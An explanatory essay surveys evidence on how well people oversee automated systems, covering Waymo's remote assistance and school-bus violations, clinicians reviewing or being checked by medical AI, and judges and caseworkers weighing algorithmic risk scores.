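This protection works best when the car has its own evidence that the advice is wrong. If an agent tells a car to proceed but the car's laser sensors detect a wall, the software has a clear reason to refuse. But a car usually requests help because its software can't determine something, such as whether a traffic light is red, so the software has little basis for recognising a wrong answer.

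According to Koopman, a Waymo car drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote agent gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell, apparently in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury. Koopman argues that such an agent is making a safety decision, even without a steering wheel. He would hold the manufacturer responsible when its system accepts bad advice, because otherwise the company can say the agent wasn't driving, and the agent can say the computer was in charge.

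Changing Lanes defends the arrangement by comparing it to air traffic control. A Waymo car can ask for clarification or refuse guidance and stay in a safe state. This is an advantage over remote driving, in which a person's mistake directly affects how the car moves. How much it helps depends on how often cars reject bad guidance, and how often they reject good guidance and stay stuck. Companies could measure both by sending cars guidance known to be wrong in simulation.

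### How a software update led Waymo's cars past school buses

In the US, drivers in both directions must generally stop when a school bus on an undivided road flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in the 2025–26 school year, and the failures involved both loops.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

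Neither part may have looked dangerous on its own. Making way for a bus is usually right, and engineers could have tested the new predictions on thousands of ordinary encounters without finding the fault. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The recall eventually covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault.

Waymo's monitoring recorded a car passing a school bus on 22 September, but engineers only later identified this as the first known case. In October they investigated a rise in such events and traced the cause. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over making way for it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and reported no collisions.

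People outside the company were also finding errors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after video showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, had documented 19 violations by late November. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

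Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because of its cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a car break the rule. The lack of reports from other cities is therefore weak evidence that the cars behaved better there.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Every affected car already had the update by then, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had reported five more incidents in November, some of which may have occurred before the update reached every car.

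### The wrong answer on 12 January

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin approached a school bus facing the other way. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

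The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and no one crashed.

The online loop had worked well until the agent answered. The car had stopped and sent a question about the one fact that mattered. Because the car was not moving, the agent had time to look carefully, and a faster connection would probably not have helped.

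In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a delay had given them outdated information. Waymo requires its agents to have a licence from the country where they work, so those in the Philippines don't need a US one, but this agent was in Michigan and did. Waymo's median delay for agents in the US is 150 milliseconds, though the delay on this call could have been longer.

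A single "No" was a weak basis for driving on, because a wrong "No" can send the car past children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait longer than necessary.

Suppose passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, and the signals are on in half the cases where a car asks an agent about them. If agents are right 99% of the time, an answer of "No" still leaves a 1% chance that the signals are on. The expected harm from driving on is then about ten times the expected harm from waiting. If a second agent also answered "No", and the two agents' mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.01%, and driving on would be better.

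A wrong answer could also affect offline learning. If a company used its agents' answers to label training images, this answer would train the next model to classify an active school bus as inactive. The bus's cameras recorded what happened, so checking the label against that video would reveal the mistake.

### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

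Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the correction, but it may still have made those incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the rest of the school year lasted about three times as long. If NHTSA had counted 10 incidents in the first nine weeks and 15 in the next 25, most would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. Growth in the fleet and closer attention from schools could also have raised the later count.

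The later incidents may also have had different causes. The fault in the recall report made cars leave because they were supposedly blocking a bus, but on 12 January the car left after an agent gave it a wrong answer. A fix for the first problem could work as intended and still not prevent the second.

The NTSB's preliminary account of the January incident does not explain why the agent answered "No", or why the software accepted the answer while the car's cameras faced the bus. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this and similar incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's query will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later violations. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA found that the correction had failed.

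Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters each week (Education Week, 2026).

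Koopman disputes the claim that the cars were better than human drivers. He roughly estimates that they broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often. To settle the disagreement, Waymo would need to publish the number of encounters and violations before and after each update, along with how often its cars asked an agent for help and how often the agents were wrong.

Waymo could also have kept its cars away from the problem while it worked on a solution, as the Austin district had asked. It later did this on freeways. Rivers reports 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips across the US until it could improve the software. A restriction like this means fewer rides for the company, but it doesn't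 rely on a car sending a request for help or on an agent giving the right answer.

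## Clinicians checking medical AI

Companies that run self-driving cars publish little about how often their remote staff give wrong answers. The evidence from medicine is better because researchers can randomly assign clinicians or patients to different arrangements. The trials cover four arrangements, which differ in what happens when the AI makes a mistake and nobody notices.

| Arrangement | How it works | Result of an unnoticed AI mistake |
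|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer, then decides | The wrong answer is likely to become the diagnosis |
| View first | The clinician records a diagnosis, then sees the AI's answer and may revise | A correct diagnosis may change to a wrong one |
| Review by risk | Software decides which cases get more human attention | A dangerous case gets less attention |
| AI as checker | The clinician decides, and software raises an alert if it detects a problem | A missed problem stays, as it would without AI; a false alert may spoil a correct decision |

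### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system stops working. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and its visual display came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue of a malfunction.

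Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it. This means they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Participants got no feedback on whether an answer was right, so they had to judge the AI against their own hearing. Even feedback might not have been enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

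Participants also did worse than the AI when it was mostly right. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the participants checking it were right only 81% of the time. They must have overridden between about 10% of its correct answers, if none of them corrected its one mistake, and about 21%, if all of them did.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The physician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the physician alone. In the first block, the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, the pair did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians alone.

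### Forming a view first

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Researchers call the second procedure a cognitive forcing technique, because it makes people think about a case before the AI can influence them.

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants to do better if they gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, but in the last block those participants scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The first group's initial answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so participants were changing correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

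The physicians' ratings suggest why, since confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. A physician who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may reasonably conclude that their own hearing is at fault. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively.

The 12-point gap is also imprecise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference in the last block could range from about 2 points in favour of forming a view first to 27 points against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that forming a view first gives little protection than that it does harm. It also took place in a laboratory, without a patient to examine, and the AI's decline was faster and more complete than most real faults would be.

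*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders using an AI that was usually right. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who formed a view first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). After physicians in the view-first group saw the AI's answer, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

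The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians in the view-first group entered their own diagnoses before the AI gave its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The 3% may be unusually low, because physicians who had already seen the AI's list could choose to add to it. Still, an AI that appears to confirm a physician's diagnosis may only be repeating it. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the physician's, and hiding that answer until the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

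Forming a view first does have another use, because it leaves a record of what physicians thought before the AI influenced them. Suppose they are right about 75% of heart sounds on their own, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, they will disagree with it in

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree in 45%, and if it falls to zero, in 75%. A hospital that logged the first answers could detect the change within a few hundred cases, even if most of its physicians noticed nothing. This would make drift visible to the people responsible for the whole system. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such faults, though they did not test this.

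### Wrong advice from a trusted system

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using standard categories. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

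| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions helped the radiologists, which widened each gap, so the table overstates how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A usable product would make fewer mistakes, and the prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would miss a larger share of them.

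Chatbots create the same problem even when physicians are trained in AI and can choose whether to consult them and whether to follow their advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. All could ask for ChatGPT's advice, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice available to one group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

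A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), let 72 AI-trained physicians consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. To reduce overreliance on that advice, the trial also showed half of the physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and score based on ratings from three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

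The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because physicians can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to doubt, and the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment may have made physicians trust the AI too much. But the light will stay green if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Clinicians can also do harm by rejecting good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) used 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases but also wrongly flagged some moderate ones. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their mistakes were in patients with a low pressure difference across the valve,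 which makes the narrowing look less serious, and these mistakes persisted despite the AI's correct flags.

### Breast cancer screening with AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard process or one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

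The AI-supported process detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. These tend to be more aggressive and include cancers that the radiologists missed.

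Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

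The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the study's goal of showing that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although the AI group also had fewer large and aggressive ones.

The increase in detection is more certain but harder to interpret. Based on the percentages, about 338 cancers were found by screening with AI and 262 without. Although AI screening found 76 more, only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next round. Finding them early may have made some easier to treat, while others might never have caused harm.

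The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but much weaker evidence that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes. The improvement could have come from the AI's marks on the images, from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers, or from radiologists dismissing false marks. Only the last of these is human oversight of the AI, and the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone.

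In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and up to 85% with AI, while the AI alone averaged 87%. The AI's advice improved the physicians' answers, but there is no sign that the physicians improved the AI's. A trial that did not test the AI alone could not have checked whether the physicians improved its answers.

The same gap affects AI ECHO INSIGHT, a trial of AI-drafted heart ultrasound reports. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the AI's interpretations were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard. The cardiologists who reviewed the drafts could not tell which ones came from the AI. These results are good evidence about the quality of the drafts, but they don't show whether the cardiologists would notice a wrong measurement.

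### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, reverses the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies below, reads their notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Each alert includes a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician decides what to do.

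In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer said the tool had helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. She said that without the tool, she would have sent the child home.

The timing of the alerts mattered. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda instead ran the check whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes, and later cut the average response time to under three seconds.

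Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

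Showing clinicians the alerts was not enough by itself. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in shadow mode, when the alerts were hidden. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The unresolved rate fell to 20%, while the shadow-mode rate stayed at 40%. In the first month, before the coaching, the tool reduced treatment errors by only an estimated 4%, and the true effect could have been zero.

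The ratings are limited because physicians judged written notes, so better record-keeping could look like better care, and because pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The physicians also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, so clinicians could not rely on a green tick to mean the plan was sound. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

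A later trial measured the effect on patients more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not demonstrate that the tool reduced treatment failure, though a modest benefit remains possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the group with the tool.

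An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged about 92% of the AI's advice to be safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its benefit. Good advice often did not change what clinicians did, as with the cardiologists who ignored correct prompts.

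### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

Overseers need to be able to judge a case without the AI, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

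The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

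Zhou is mainly concerned that the patients in the two periods may have differed. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference cannot explain the drop. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. But they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much doctors find.

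Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits.

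van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the drop as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other parts. They recommend regular sessions without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only well-designed trials could settle the matter.

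A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura and colleagues, followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomised either, so other improvements could have hidden a loss of skill.

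The Polish results therefore justify monitoring doctors' unaided performance, but they are weak evidence of lasting harm. But a change of habit would still matter for oversight. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI. A doctor who waits for the software to highlight a growth is unlikely to find one the software misses, even if their skill is intact.

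At Penda, clinicians' own work seems to have improved with AI. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first response to any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among those who did not see them, it stayed at 45–50%. The clinicians who saw alerts may have learned what the tool looked for as well as how to treat patients better. They had to attempt each decision before the tool responded, which may help to preserve skill. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, highlights growths while the doctor is still searching. No trial has compared the two approaches directly.

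### What separates the helpful arrangements from the harmful ones

In the arrangements that worked well, some human judgement remained even when the AI made a mistake. Penda's clinicians examined the patient before the tool responded, and a radiologist in MASAI read even the mammograms with low risk scores. But the view-first group in the heart-sound experiment also made an independent judgement first, and often abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

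The difference may lie in what clinicians could do about a disagreement. An alert at Penda might point out that a patient's vital signs were missing, which the clinician could check and correct. The traffic light in the ChatGPT trial also gave physicians information specific to the case. The heart-sound AI labelled recordings "normal" or "abnormal" without giving a reason, so participants could only replay the recording and decide which answer to trust. On this evidence, a hospital should give clinicians a way to investigate a disagreement rather than rely on the order in which they see the answers.

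The quality of the AI could also explain much of the difference. Experts approved of 92% of the red alerts they reviewed at Penda, while the researchers in the heart-sound experiment made the AI fail completely. Penda's clinicians might have done badly with an AI that was wrong half the time, and the heart-sound participants would have done better if the AI had always been right and they had accepted every answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test all four arrangements using the same AI with the same inserted errors, with the AI alone and clinicians alone as controls.

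## Officials checking automated judgements about people

An official who reviews a risk score for a defendant or a family may never learn whether it was right, because the official's decision can prevent anyone from finding out. A hospital, by contrast, can often check a diagnosis later against a biopsy or the patient's recovery. Unfairness usually shows only across many cases, as with the hiring software in the earlier example. And when an official overrides a score, the decision may reflect prejudice as well as knowledge.

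### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this problem using 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic US. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed a court date or were arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct.

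Judges released 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and 132 of those released later committed misconduct. The other 170 were not released, so no one knows whether they would have done so. The misconduct rate for all 1,000 would be 13.2% if none of the 170 would have misbehaved and 30.2% if all of them would have. When the researchers allowed for both extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the city's risk-scoring tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

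They narrowed this range by comparing judges. The court assigned cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released just over 70% and others more than 95%. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

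That is 147 people in every 1,000, only 15 more than the 132 already counted. By this estimate, about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, compared with 16% of those the judges released. The judges may therefore have detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. But the margin of error is wide, and the true figure for detained defendants could be as high as about 20%.

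Missing outcomes also affect offline learning. The city tested its tool on defendants whom judges had released, so those judges' decisions determined which cases it could learn from.

### When officials know something the score leaves out

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The score reflects the higher of two predictions: that the county will remove a child from home, or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

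For a time, a fault made the software read some records as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the call workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports.

The workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score the software displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

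Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, not much less than the 66% they investigated of all cases marked as mandatory. Among cases with lower displayed scores, they showed no clear tendency to discount overestimates.

These workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience helped, but they could not test this. They question whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well.

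The study compares decisions with the corrected score, which is an imperfect standard because it predicts whether the county will remove a child and does not directly measure danger to the child. Later decisions about services give some support to the workers' choices. After investigating cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others. But families the county did not investigate had no such second assessment.

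The call workers reduced the effect of the fault, apparently without recognising it. They saw only the final score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have revealed the false zeros. Such a list might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

### When overrides make decisions worse

The bail judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and details that the tool did not use, such as a description of the charges. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

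A judge might override the tool because they are more lenient than its designers, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

Δ*M* = *M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>tool</sub>

Here *M*<sub>judge</sub> is the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, and *M*<sub>tool</sub> is the estimated rate if the tool had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge's discretion increased misconduct.

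On average, it increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is much less certain and could be from about 41% to 97%.

The remaining 10% did better than the tool, and the more accurate judges tended to produce smaller racial disparities. Good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, so a court could not tell them apart by counting overrides. Years of experience did not predict skill either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

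The difference seems to come from how judges used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

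Re-arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A more important limit is that the judges usually decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had little of the first-hand information that Allegheny's call workers got from each call.

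The two studies also used different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether decisions moved towards the corrected score, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether overrides produced better outcomes than the tool alone. Allegheny's workers did move towards the corrected score, but their overrides might not have led to better outcomes than following the tool.

Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to a defendant's risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that bail decisions changed when judges began to receive recommendations, even though the risk predictions stayed the same. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025)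 reports that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

### Bias in the advice and in the reviewer

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers remove discrimination from a tool's advice. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. None took part as public officials, but choosing between applicants raises the same problem of bias.

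The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying borrowed money. The researchers used the applicants' results to train two kinds of model. The biased models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out both, though other inputs, such as income, can still differ between men and women.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one kind of model. The researchers told those with advice whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Payment depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

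The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the advice 50% of the time. This weak influence still changed whom the professionals favoured overall. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair advice showed no gender preference, and those with the biased advice favoured men. The biased advice also disadvantaged Italians, while the fair advice did not reduce nationality bias.

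No participant could have seen this shift in their own 12 choices. Participants' personal preferences also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it, so they added their own bias without cancelling the tool's.

Most participants would have earned more by following either kind of model every time. The researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on, so this result may exaggerate the value of the advice. In interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

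Biased advice may have more influence when little else separates the applicants. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

Reviewers may also treat the same error differently depending on who they are told made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI, then measured how far each teacher's final mark was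 from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh marks, the distance was 22% larger with the AI label after adjustment for differences between teachers. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels could be due to chance. The researchers call the distance a "grading fairness gap", but it measures the error in one mark, not inequality between groups of students.

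The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to change the suggested mark. Leaving the mark at 5 would have been an error of three points, and teachers removed only about half of that on average, even when they had a checklist and the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague. The task had no consequences for a real student, which may have made them less careful, but they also had a list of the right answers, which is rare in real marking.

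### When employers discourage overrides

An official's willingness to override a system also depends on the employer. The EDPS describes a system that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the result, which Article 14 requires, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

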